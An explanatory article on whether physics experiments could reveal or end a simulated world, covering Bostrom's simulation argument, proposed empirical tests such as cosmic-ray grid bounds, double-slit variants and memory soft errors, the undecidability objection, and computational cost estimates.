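# Could a physics experiment reveal or end a simulated world?

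## The simulation argument and the ways a simulated world could end

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that the world, including the people in it, is a computation running on a machine outside it. If this is true, the world lasts only as long as the machine works and its operators (the simulators) keep it running. People inside the simulation might then do things that bring its end closer. A physics experiment might show everyone that the world is a simulation, and so ruin whatever the simulators wanted it for. A large enough computation might take more computing power to simulate than they are willing to provide. A cosmic-ray detector or a building full of processors might be enough, though neither would look dangerous by ordinary standards.

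Whether this question deserves attention depends first on how likely it is that the world is a simulation. People have speculated since ancient times that life might be a dream, but that speculation alone is no reason to cancel an experiment. The modern discussion starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's stronger argument that ordinary beliefs about future technology commit people to taking the simulation hypothesis seriously.

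### Bostrom's three alternatives

The argument concerns ancestor simulations, meaning simulations of the simulators' own past that are detailed enough to contain conscious people. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at humanity's level survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they would have most of the technology that physical law allows, including enormous computers.
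2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The argument rules out a fairly common combination of beliefs, though it does not establish which of the three is true. Someone who expects humanity's descendants to run a great many ancestor simulations cannot also take for granted that this is the original history. Writers on the subject call the original reality the basement level. It is not itself a simulation, and all simulations ultimately depend on its computers.

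The simulation argument depends on a computer being able to hold a conscious mind, an assumption philosophers call substrate-independence. Bostrom needs only a modest version of it, that reproducing a brain's computations in fine detail, perhaps down to single synapses, also produces experience. He does not need every program that behaves like a person to be conscious. Most philosophers of mind, though not all, accept something like this assumption. If it is false, the inhabitants of any ancestor simulation would have no experiences, and anyone who does have experiences could conclude that they are not among them.

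The computers also have to be powerful enough. Bostrom estimated that simulating one brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Some 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and a year has about 30 million seconds, so simulating the mental history of humankind would take roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations. (Bostrom's paper gives totals about ten times smaller, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the higher figure for the brain, it could run the whole simulation tens of thousands of times every second.

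That sum includes almost nothing but brains, which is reasonable only for a shortcut simulation, where the program computes fine detail only if the inhabitants would notice its absence. The program can leave the inside of the Earth blank and fill in what an electron microscope shows when somebody looks. A full-detail simulation computes the physics everywhere, and Bostrom thought that simulating the entire universe this way was infeasible without radically new physics.

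The three alternatives fall out of a short formula. Let *p* be the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman, *q* the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilization runs. Assume that a simulated history contains as many people, on average, as a real one. For every real history there are then *p* × *q* × *N* simulated ones, and the fraction *F* of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

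*F* = (*p* × *q* × *N*) / (*p* × *q* × *N* + 1)

As an invented example, if one civilization in ten becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million, then *p* × *q* × *N* is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and *F* is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With the same *N*, *p* × *q* would have to fall to one in a million for *F* to be one half. The hardware estimates allow *N* to be far larger than a million, and *p* × *q* would then have to be even smaller. This is why the first two alternatives need the words "almost no". If posthuman civilizations, or those interested in running simulations, were merely rare, the third alternative would still hold.

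*F* describes a population. Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle to get from *F* to what a person should believe about themselves. If a fraction *x* of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing in your own experience indicates which group you belong to, then your credence (your degree of belief, between 0 and 1) that you live in one should be *x*. Bostrom compares this to carrying a stretch of junk DNA that has no visible effects. Anyone who knows that 30% of people carry it, and hasn't taken a test, should think it 30% likely that they do.

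One objection is that humanity may have come first, with all the simulations still to be built. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, answers that simulated people are in no better position to tell, so if everyone guesses that they came before the simulations, almost everyone is wrong. The principle still has critics, including the philosopher Brian Weatherson. A separate doubt is whether people inside a simulation could trust their evidence about what computers can do.

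### What credence people draw from it

Living in a simulation is near-certain only if the first two alternatives are false, and nobody has much evidence about either. In 2003 Bostrom recommended dividing credence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. The philosopher Preston Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, interprets this as about a one-in-three chance of living in a simulation, or odds of 1:2.

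Other estimates are similar. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, attributes an estimate of about 20% to Bostrom's 2005 writing and one of roughly 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers in 2022. Replying to a critic in *The Simulation Argument* (2009), Bostrom wrote that we are probably not in a simulation, which surprises people who know the argument only by reputation. The 2025 FAQ refers to a "substantial probability" without giving a number, partly because a number would suggest more precision than anyone has.

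In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) put the probability that we live in a simulation at just under one half. He merged Bostrom's first two alternatives because both mean that nobody makes simulations with conscious people in them. That left two hypotheses, that someone makes such simulations or that no one does, and he gave each a starting probability of one half. The only evidence, that a thinking being exists to ask the question, is certain under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change their probabilities.

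Now average over the two. If no one makes simulations, the chance of living at the basement level is 1. If someone does, and there are *M* simulated worlds in all, the chance is 1/(*M* + 1). Weighting each case by one half gives

chance of living at the basement level = 1/2 + 1/(2(*M* + 1))

With a thousand simulated worlds, the chance of living in a simulation is 49.95%. As the number of simulated worlds grows, the chance approaches one half but never reaches it.

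So the result of one half reflects the starting assumption. Had Kipping kept Bostrom's alternatives apart and given each a probability of one third, the same calculation would have produced just under one third. Kipping also concedes that even odds may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, which is much more complicated than the alternative. The result is much less useful as a measurement than as a correction to people like Elon Musk, who has put the odds of living in base reality at a billion to one. People who make such claims assume that someone makes simulations, and then count them. Kipping also found that the estimated chance of living in a simulation would jump toward certainty if humanity began running ancestor simulations itself, because that would rule out the hypothesis that no one ever does.

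None of these figures is the probability that the world will be shut down. A shutdown would also require simulators who would end the world, or a machine that would fail, in response to something people do. The argument for the three alternatives includes no estimate of how likely that is.

### From an action inside to an event outside

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the ways in which intelligent life originating on Earth could go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Simulation shutdown is third in its list of sudden extinctions, after nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and just before a badly programmed superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond the best human thinkers in nearly every field. The list runs roughly from most to least probable, though Bostrom offered the order as a basis for discussion and did not estimate the probability of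 shutdown. Bostrom expected some readers to find the entry frivolous, but argued that leaving it out would be intellectually dishonest until someone refuted the simulation argument.

According to the survey, human actions or something unrelated to them might prompt a shutdown. People's decisions matter only in the first case, which could happen in at least four ways.

Discovering that a world is simulated could spoil the simulation's purpose. Suppose the simulators are running an ancestor simulation to research what would have happened if history had gone differently. To find out what caused the First World War, they might run many histories with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. If the inhabitants of one history found proof that they lived in a simulation and changed course because of it, that history would no longer resemble anything that happened at the basement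 level. Greene uses this point to argue against testing the hypothesis, while allowing that some simulations may be designed to study such a discovery. Philosophical argument seems safe, since people at the basement level would think of it too. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, arguing that undeniable glitches could lead to a shutdown but speculation could not.

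A simulated world could end because it requires too much computing power, whatever its inhabitants believe. Bostrom raised this possibility in 2003, noting that even one posthuman civilization might take a prohibitive amount of computation to simulate. In that case, the simulators could be expected to end the world just as its inhabitants were about to become posthuman. The obvious way for inhabitants to increase the load is to run simulations of their own, because computers at the basement level must carry out every operation in a nested simulation. Ordinary computers also add to the load. A simulation can save computation by faking a distant galaxy, but people check what their computers produce, so the simulators may have to reproduce each machine down to its logic elements. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that as humanity builds more and faster computers, simulating them could come to take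 more computing power than simulating brains. The simulators might decide to stop providing the resources, or their computer might run out of capacity.

A simulation could also fail without anyone deciding to end it. Physicists or engineers might produce a condition that the simulators never tested and the code can't handle. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* traces possible glitches to avoidable programming mistakes as well as to limited computing power, and Turchin and colleagues think that a simulation could collapse if glitches overwhelmed it. This would require simulators who can build a world but are careless enough to leave it fragile. Bostrom instead supposes a superintelligent civilization that has had eons to perfect its methods and can restart from a saved copy when something breaks.

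Finally, a simulation might end because it has served its purpose. Turchin and colleagues reason that every simulator has limited computing power and will therefore stop a run once its task is complete, probably long before the simulated universe would reach any natural end. They think many simulations would model either a global catastrophe or the origin of the first artificial general intelligence, and would stop soon afterward. People inside would then end their world by reaching a milestone, even though the simulation had run as its makers intended. This reasoning depends on a guess about what simulators want to know and a further guess that they would see no value in continuing a finished run.

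How to reduce the risk depends on which of these things would end the simulation. Keeping an experimental result secret might help if the danger is discovery, but it would not keep the machine from being overloaded. Limits on computing would not prevent a crash caused by a single exotic measurement.

### Ending a world and changing it

Termination is the permanent end of a simulation, whether its simulators stop it or their computer fails. Alteration is anything less, such as a pause, a rewind, a repair or an edit of people's memories. Writers on the subject tend to focus on termination because it is the worst case, but most of the triggers above could lead to alteration instead.

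In his 2003 paper, Bostrom writes that if someone noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit the brains of those who knew about it, or go back a few seconds and rerun the simulation so that the anomaly never appeared. In the 2025 FAQ, he adds that simulators could step in to keep a civilization from using too much computing power, or could end the civilization without necessarily ending the individuals in it. Pausing the simulation would be milder. Nobody inside would notice, however long the pause lasted outside, because their clocks are part of the program.

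The boundary is less clear than the definitions imply. Rewinding a simulation by a few seconds would barely affect its inhabitants, but rewinding it by a century would remove everyone born in that time, even though the simulation continues. Greene also argues that some simulators might not bother with repairs, because if they alter a research simulation heavily, they may no longer be able to use it to answer the question they built it for.

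Nobody has observed a simulation being terminated or altered. People do report glitches, but Bostrom is very skeptical of these reports, since hallucination, faulty memory and fraud would produce them whether or not the world is simulated. The lack of evidence offers only limited reassurance, because a terminated world would have no survivors to describe the event, and a competent edit of memories would leave no one who remembered it. The case for the hazard therefore rests entirely on argument.

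## Physics experiments that could show the world is simulated

Several researchers have tried to test the simulation hypothesis with physical experiments, called simulation probes here. Each probe begins with a guess about how the simulators built their program, because researchers need some idea of where a flaw would be before they can look for it. The guesses are based on familiar computing technology: the grids on which physicists model nuclear forces, the graphics engines of video games, and memory chips that stray particles can corrupt.

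### A grid beneath space

To calculate the force that holds protons and neutrons together, physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and compute the fields only there. They use this method, lattice quantum chromodynamics (lattice QCD), to simulate boxes a few femtometres across (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, about the size of a proton). In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) supposed that simulators might build a whole universe this way. They asked what its inhabitants would see if the simulators had used a cubic grid and the version of the method that needs the least computation. The test is aimed at full-detail simulations, because the grid would fill all of space.

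A cubic grid gives space preferred directions. The next point along an axis is one spacing away, while the next point along a cube's long diagonal is 1.73 spacings away. This hardly affects a low-energy particle, whose quantum wavelength stretches over an enormous number of points, but it matters a great deal once the wavelength shrinks to about the size of the spacing.

In continuous space, the energy *E* of a massless particle depends only on the size of its momentum and not on its direction. In units where the speed of light and Planck's constant drop out, *E*² = *k*₁² + *k*₂² + *k*₃², where the three *k*'s are the momentum along each axis. On a grid with spacing *b*, the rule for a particle such as the photon becomes

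sinh²(*bE*/2) = sin²(*bk*₁/2) + sin²(*bk*₂/2) + sin²(*bk*₃/2)

When *b* is tiny, each function is nearly equal to its argument, and the rule reduces to the ordinary one. The two rules differ at high momentum. Because a sine never exceeds 1, the energy has a maximum, which depends on direction. It is about 1.76/*b* along an axis, where only one sine contributes, and about 2.63/*b* along the long diagonal, where all three do. So a universe on a grid would have a maximum particle energy on the order of 1/*b*, and that limit would vary across the sky.

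Cosmic rays are the most energetic particles observed, and their numbers drop sharply near 10²⁰ electronvolts (eV). Physicists expected this drop without assuming a grid, because a proton above a certain energy collides with the faint microwave radiation that fills space and loses energy, an effect known as the GZK cutoff. Beane and colleagues reasoned that the grid's energy ceiling cannot lie below the energies that cosmic rays reach. Setting 1/*b* equal to the cutoff gives an inverse spacing of at least about 10¹¹ gigaelectronvolts (GeV), so the points are at most about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, a trillionth of the width of a proton. Their paper puts the cutoff at 6 × 10²⁰ eV, whereas Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) give about 5 × 10¹⁹ eV in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of technology in the universe. The lower figure would roughly halve the minimum inverse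 spacing, a small change for an estimate this rough.

If the grid itself caused the cutoff, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive from directions that showed the symmetry of a cube, and that pattern would be evidence of the grid. If the spacing were much finer, the microwave radiation would slow the protons down before they reached energies high enough to reveal the grid, and the sky would look the same as it would without one.

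No cubic pattern has turned up. The Pierre Auger Collaboration, which runs the largest cosmic-ray observatory, reported in 2025 that the energy spectrum shows no significant change with celestial latitude, from the southern pole of the sky to about 45 degrees north. The analysis used about 310,000 cosmic rays, though only a small share were near the cutoff. The collaboration does find that somewhat more cosmic rays come from one side of the sky than from the other, but a cubic grid would not explain this because it looks the same in opposite directions. Auger's data also suggest that many of the most energetic particles are nuclei heavier than protons. A nucleus divides its energy among its protons and neutrons, so each of them probes the grid at a lower energy than the nucleus's total. The drop in cosmic rays near the cutoff may also partly reflect the limits of whatever accelerates them.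 Both points make the 2012 bound less secure.

Beane and colleagues drew a weaker bound on the grid spacing from the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that acts like a tiny magnet. The lattice method that needs the least computation changes a particle's magnetism by an amount proportional to its mass times the grid spacing. In 2012 the muon's measured magnetism differed from the predicted value by 3.6 standard deviations. If the grid caused the whole difference, the inverse spacing would be about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. A coarser grid would have produced a larger difference than the measured one.

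That difference, the best hint of a positive result, has since disappeared. Fermilab's Muon g-2 experiment published its final measurement in June 2025, with a precision of 127 parts per billion, and it agrees within the uncertainties with the revised prediction that theorists issued the same year. With the new numbers, the 2012 formula gives a higher bound of roughly 10⁸ GeV, which is still a thousand times weaker than the one from cosmic rays. The revised prediction, which removed the difference, relies heavily on lattice QCD, the technique that inspired the test.

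Comparing two ways of measuring the strength of electromagnetism gave a bound of about 4 × 10⁸ GeV on the grid's inverse spacing. Atoms don't provide a useful test, because a grid with an inverse spacing of 10⁸ GeV would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by about 10⁻²⁶ eV, far too little to detect.

The bounds from magnetism also assume that the simulators did not correct for the errors that the grid introduces. Physicists already make such corrections in their own lattice calculations, and Beane and colleagues concede that only the very earliest universe simulations would lack them. The magnetic tests would largely fail to detect a corrected simulation, though its particles would still have a maximum energy. Beane and colleagues also had to assume that someone will find a way to put gravity and the weak nuclear force on a grid, which nobody had managed.

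*Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) reports physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's objection that attempts to reproduce nature with a step-by-step algorithm usually clash with the symmetries of Einstein's relativity, and that physicists who looked for such clashes found none. Hossenfelder is right that Bostrom's argument assumes an algorithm can reproduce nature, which nobody knows how to do. Still, a simulation on a fine enough grid would pass every test so far. The Planck length, at which many physicists expect the ordinary idea of space to fail, is tens of millions of times smaller than the grid spacing that cosmic rays can probe.

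### Rendering the world on demand

A simulation that takes shortcuts might not have a grid. In *On testing the simulation theory*, Campbell, Owhadi and colleagues (2017) modeled such a simulation on video games. The game *No Man's Sky* can offer more than 18 quintillion planets because it generates a landscape only when a player gets there. They assumed that a computer with limited resources would handle physics in the same way, settling on a definite result only when the information becomes available to a conscious observer. A laboratory detector would not count as an observer, because it is part of what the computer generates.

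Campbell and colleagues' tests are variations on the double-slit experiment. Light that passes through two narrow slits builds up bright and dark stripes on a screen, even when the photons arrive one at a time. If the apparatus detects which slit each photon went through, the stripes disappear. Campbell and colleagues hypothesized that the stripes disappear only if a record of the path is available when somebody looks at the screen, so detection alone wouldn't remove them.

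In the simplest version, the experimenters leave the detectors at the slits switched on but unplug the cables to the recorder. Stripes on the screen would count as a success. In another version, they store each run's path data on one USB drive and its screen data on another. After many runs, they destroy a random half of the path drives beyond recovery before opening the screen data. The test succeeds if stripes appear in exactly the runs whose path drives were destroyed.

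Standard quantum mechanics predicts no stripes in either version. Stripes appear only if nothing anywhere distinguishes the two paths, and a working detector distinguishes them whether or not a cable is plugged in. *The Quantum Handshake Explored* (2023) describes a case with no detector at the slits, in which the light from one slit is polarized vertically and the light from the other horizontally. The stripes vanish because the polarization marks the path. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *Famous double-slit experiment holds up when stripped to its quantum essentials* (2025) reports that a team there used two single atoms as the slits in an idealized version of the experiment. According to Physics World, small changes in the atoms revealed the photon's path, and the results matched quantum theory. Destroying a USB drive doesn't bring the stripes back, because it scatters the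 path information into debris and heat after the positions of the dots have already been saved on the other drive.

Campbell and colleagues took encouragement from the delayed-choice quantum eraser, an experiment that seems to show the opposite. A crystal produces pairs of linked photons. One photon of each pair goes to the screen, and its partner goes to a set of detectors. Some detectors reveal the path, and others erase the information about it. When physicists sort the hits on the screen by what happened to the partner, stripes appear among the hits whose path information was erased, even if the erasure came after the photon reached the screen.

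The stripes appear only when the hits are sorted by which detector registered their partners. Two detectors register partners whose path information has been erased, and one group of hits has bright stripes where the other has dark ones, so the stripes cancel when the groups are combined. The unsorted screen therefore never shows stripes, whatever happens to the partners. Campbell and colleagues proposed removing the device that matches the pairs and looking for stripes on the screen alone, but standard theory predicts a smooth smear.

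The same cancellation undermines their plan to predict the erasure before it happens. They calculated that if the first photon lands at position *x*, the chance that the path information will survive is 1/(1 + 2cos²(π*x*/*a*)), where *a* is the distance between stripes. At a dark stripe the cosine is zero and the chance is 1, which would let a microprocessor report the result of a random event in advance. But the formula treats all the erased photons as a single striped group, and the chance is one half everywhere when both groups are counted.

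The most elaborate proposal by Campbell and colleagues adds a switch and a delay of about a minute. The experimenter sees where a photon landed and then decides whether to keep the path information. If this later decision fixed which pattern the photon had followed, the experimenter could keep the path information only for hits in the regions that the striped pattern favors, and the probabilities of all possible positions would no longer add up to 1. Campbell and colleagues correctly conclude that the hits cannot depend on the later decision in this way.

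They call the test likely to succeed because every possible outcome would be a paradox or a discontinuity in the rendering of reality. But they expect stripes on the unsorted screen when the experimenter looks only after the erasure, while ordinary quantum mechanics predicts none, no matter when anyone looks. Their scheme would apparently classify the absence of stripes as a discontinuity, so the test would count the result that ordinary quantum mechanics predicts as a success and could not provide evidence for a simulation.

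Even a real anomaly would support a different hypothesis from Bostrom's, because Campbell's observers are players whose consciousness lies outside the program.

Campbell's supporters nevertheless raised money for the tests on Kickstarter, according to Felton's *Controversial Physicists Say They Are About To Test Whether We're Living In A Simulation* (2024). In August 2024, the Center for Unification of Consciousness and Science announced in a press release, *New quantum experiments to test simulation hypothesis and its connection to consciousness*, that two teams had begun the first experiment, one under Farbod Khoshnoud at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, and the other at an unnamed Canadian university. The University of Arizona's conference profile of Campbell, *TSC 2026 Speaker*, still gives late 2023 or early 2024 as the expected date for first results.

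The only news of an outcome is a personal communication cited in the Psi Encyclopedia's *Thomas Warren Campbell*, an entry in a reference work on psychical research. David Chartrand, the executive director of Campbell's center, reported that seven quantum-eraser experiments over three years at Polytechnique Montréal had falsified one version of the hypothesis. The encyclopedia treats this as provisional until someone publishes it. The report is easier to believe because standard physics predicts such a result and because it comes from Campbell's own organization. The entry mentions no result from Pomona and records that in April 2026 the project's own materials still described the program as ongoing.

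### Memory errors above and below ground

A third approach is to look for faults in the simulators' hardware. When a cosmic ray or a radioactive decay product hits a memory chip, it can flip a stored bit without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. Alexander (2018), in *A type of simulation which some experimental evidence suggests we don't live in*, asked what would happen if the simulators' computer had soft errors too.

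The argument works only if the simulators' machine stores each bit of our computers in a single bit of its own, and particles in the simulators' world sometimes flip the machine's bits. Barriers inside the simulation must also fail to protect the machine. A memory chip in our world would then keep having errors no matter how deep it was buried.

IBM had already run a suitable experiment years earlier for its own purposes, so Alexander didn't need to run one. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross and colleagues, 1996) reports 24 soft errors in 864 memory modules run for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building. The team then moved the same modules to a vault under about 20 metres of rock and ran them for 5,863 hours with no soft errors. The surface rate would have produced about 30.

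Seeing no errors in a limited time doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. O'Gorman and colleagues could say with 90% confidence that the underground rate was below 450 errors per billion chip-hours, compared with 5,950 at the surface. So errors from outside the world could still occur at up to about 8% of the surface rate. Alexander claims only to have found evidence against one very specific type of simulation, and suggests that any testable prediction on the subject may have to be this specific.

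The design is also unlikely, because computers in our world already repair most soft errors with error-correcting codes, and simulators who can run a universe would presumably do the same.

If errors had turned up in the vault, they would have been hard to interpret. IBM tested another type of chip under 200 metres of rock and did find errors, which the researchers traced to small amounts of radioactive polonium and other contaminants in the chips. Errors in larger systems are even harder to interpret. *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (2024) cites an earlier study of computing clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which the rate of uncorrected memory errors was not associated with cosmic ray intensity. Memory can fail in many ordinary ways, so nobody takes those errors as a sign of failing hardware at the basement level of reality.

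According to Turchin and colleagues, the grid test and the memory test were the only experiments performed by 2019 to find out whether the world is a simulation. But both used data from people who were investigating something else.

### Searching for bugs in physical law

In *Does the Universe Have Bugs?*, the astronomer Wenbiao Han (2026) proposes a much broader search called adversarial physics. Physicists usually test their theories with higher energies or more precise measurements. Han wants them to pick something that physics seems to forbid and look for an arrangement of matter, fields and timing that makes it possible. Han calls such an arrangement a "cosmic bug" if it reliably gives people an ability they had thought was out of reach.

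Han states that the idea requires neither a simulation nor a designer. Most such bugs would be loopholes in people's understanding, where known laws permit more than anyone had realized. Others might reveal new physics. The most speculative goal is to control local physical rules that current theory treats as fixed, and Han admits that nobody knows whether this is possible.

The approach borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. There are too many combinations to test them all. A sequence of 30 laser pulses, each with one of four phases, has about 10¹⁸ versions, and trying one per millisecond would take about 36 million years. Han therefore relies heavily on artificial intelligence to propose arrangements that people would not think of and to learn from each result where to look next. In one experiment with ultracold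 atoms, a machine-learning system adjusted 16 settings, which had about 10¹⁶ combinations on a coarse grid, and finished its task after about 30 trials. Han warns that a search for bugs may not go as quickly, since nobody knows whether there are any to find.

Han also sets strict conditions for a discovery. Researchers must say in advance which limit they are attacking, what resources they may use and what would count as success. They must also include the runs that failed. A worked example that closely resembles the quantum eraser shows why the failed runs matter. Two people share a pair of entangled particles, and one of them applies a filter to her particle. If they look only at the runs where the filter succeeds, her choice of setting appears to affect the other particle instantly. But the filter fails half the time. When they include the failed runs, the other person's measurements look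 the same whichever setting she chose, so no signal has passed between them.

So far this is a proposal, and Han reports no bugs. A search that finds nothing would still produce what Han calls a "no-bug bound", a statement that a given limit withstood a given range of attacks. Adversarial physics matters to the simulation question mainly because it would deliberately create untested conditions that might crash a simulation.

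### What a positive or a null result would tell

An experiment that looks for signs of a simulation and finds none counts only against the design it assumed, although a positive result could in principle support the simulation hypothesis as a whole. As an illustration, if we start from the one-in-three credence that Greene takes from Bostrom and assume that one simulation in a hundred has a flaw the experiment would certainly detect, finding nothing lowers the credence from 33.3% to 33.1%.

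If the experiment finds the anomaly, how far the credence rises depends on how easily something else could have caused it. If a world without the flaw had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the same reading, the credence rises to about 85%. If the chance was one in ten, because instruments drift and theories are incomplete, it rises only to about 35%. A positive result can therefore change the credence much more than a null one, but only after researchers have excluded nearly every ordinary cause.

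Ordinary causes are usually the best explanation for a strange experimental result. *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* (2020) considers simulators who spy on the quantum information inside their simulation. Their measurements would disturb it, and inhabitants with precise enough instruments might detect the noise. But two cryptographers who found this noise while testing a secure quantum channel would conclude that somebody was eavesdropping on the line, and they would have no reason to suspect anyone outside the universe. The discovery of pulsars supports their caution. Vidal and colleagues recount that the astronomers who made the discovery at first suspected an alien signal and delayed their announcement until they had a physical explanation.

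Even an anomaly that survives every check might only reveal new physics. Suppose cosmic rays did arrive in a cubic pattern. Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction can also break the symmetry of space, though an exactly cubic pattern would point more specifically to a grid. But space could be a grid without being simulated, and physicists had already considered theories in which it consists of separate points joined by links. Concluding that somebody built the grid would require a further argument, perhaps the simulation argument itself.

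An intelligible message in the sky would be stronger evidence of an author than a rounding error would be. The physicists Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee suggested in 2006 that a creator could have written one into the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Vidal and colleagues mention the idea among their possible signs, along with a later rebuttal.

Some evidence points against simulation, but it is equally narrow. Vidal and colleagues cite work showing that a certain quantum effect would be exponentially hard to simulate on an ordinary computer. This is evidence against simulators who have only ordinary computers, but little evidence against those with quantum computers or a different physics. Every null result described here has the same limit, because a skeptic can always imagine better simulators.

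### The claim that simulation is impossible

A general proof that the world is not simulated would remove the need to test one simulation design at a time. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) believe they have one. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, they conclude that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible."

Faizal and colleagues begin with a hypothetical final theory of physics, written as a finite list of axioms from which a computer could derive consequences. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that if such a theory is consistent and can express ordinary arithmetic, some true statements in its language cannot be proved from its axioms. Alfred Tarski proved that such a theory cannot define truth for its own language, and Gregory Chaitin proved that it cannot settle statements above a certain level of complexity.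 Faizal and colleagues identify some of these unprovable truths with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They argue that since no algorithm can derive such facts, nature must contain something beyond algorithms, which a simulation would have to leave out because it is an algorithm.

Redden replied in *Provability vs. Execution* (December 2025) that the argument confuses proving things about a process with running it. The example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to a few fixed rules. No general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet any home computer can run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require knowing this. Undecidability would block a simulation only if getting from one moment to the next in nature required solving an undecidable problem. That would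 be hypercomputation, which no ordinary computer can do, and nobody has shown that it occurs.

Redden's objection is right, and it removes the step the conclusion depends on. Many of the results that Faizal and colleagues cite are about prediction. One is that no algorithm can decide, for every model of a material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy state and the next. That theorem concerns idealized materials of infinite size, whereas a program that simulates a finite lump of matter only has to compute what the lump does next.

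Faizal and colleagues answer that nature contains an additional layer that certifies truths no algorithm can reach. But they introduce this layer in their own framework and then use it to argue that no algorithm could reproduce the world, so their argument assumes much of what they set out to prove. They draw support from the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can recognize truths no machine could prove. Many logicians and philosophers reject that argument.

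Observation could not easily prove them right either. All the measurements people have ever made form a finite record, and a program could reproduce any finite record, if only by storing it as a list. A shortcut simulation would need to produce only that record. Even the discovery of hypercomputation would not settle the question. Vidal and colleagues mention theoretical work on rotating black holes whose surrounding spacetime might allow it. They write that finding such computing possible might count against the simulation hypothesis, or might mean that advanced civilizations have more powerful computers than anyone had imagined.

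## How heavy computation or untested conditions might crash a simulation

Running a warehouse full of processors could add to the simulators' computing load, depending on how their program works. It would add nothing to a simulation that computes every particle, because that program was already computing the silicon's particles when the silicon was sand. Turning sand into processors changes how the particles move, but the program still updates the same number of them at each step.

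A simulation that takes shortcuts could treat sand as a patch of color and texture while nobody examines the grains. Once silicon from that sand is running in processors, people read the outputs and act on them, so the program has to compute something it used to skip. Bostrom's 2003 paper allowed for this by exempting from its shortcuts any system that people build to exploit microscopic detail and get results they can verify.

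Turchin and colleagues list overload first among ten ways a simulation might end, assuming that the program does not normally compute individual atoms. Their example is Bitcoin, whose network performed about 10²³ operations per second in 2019. Its machines search for numbers that pass a mathematical test. Finding one takes an enormous number of attempts, but anyone can check it quickly, so simulators could not substitute plausible-looking guesses.

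Bitcoin's 2019 level of 10²³ operations per second is small by the standards of the simulation argument. Bostrom's figures for the brain imply that simulating eight billion people takes roughly 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per second, and the planet-mass computer he cites could perform 10⁴². Computing on Earth would have to double about 63 times from Bitcoin's 2019 level to use that computer's full capacity, or about 43 times if it were running a million histories at once. At one doubling a year, ordinary computers would become a problem for such simulators in several decades, and sooner for simulators with less computing power.

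### The cost of computing everything

It matters, then, which kind of simulation anyone could afford to run. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) estimated the cost from two physical limits. One caps the information that a region of space can hold. A region with radius *R* and energy *E* (counting its mass as energy) can hold at most

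2π*ER* / (*ħc* ln 2) bits,

where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. The other limit sets a minimum price for handling a bit. Erasing one at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza assumed that the simulators' computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave radiation that fills space. A warmer machine would need more energy.

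| What the program computes | Finest detail | Information | Minimum energy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 10⁷⁵ bits | 3 × 10⁵² joules | A whole globular cluster of stars converted to energy |
| Low-resolution Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | Two minutes of the Sun's output |

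These energy estimates cover only writing the data down once. Vazza expects a full-detail simulation of Earth to need about as much energy again at every time step.

For the low-resolution Earth, Vazza chose the coarsest grid he thought consistent with existing measurements. Neutrinos from other galaxies pass through the planet, and the most energetic ones detected carry about 10¹⁷ electronvolts. A particle's wavelength shrinks as its energy grows, and at that energy it is 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Vazza reasoned that a grid coarser than that could not represent such a neutrino. Cosmic rays reach higher energies, but they stop in the atmosphere, so a simulation of the Earth's interior could leave them out.

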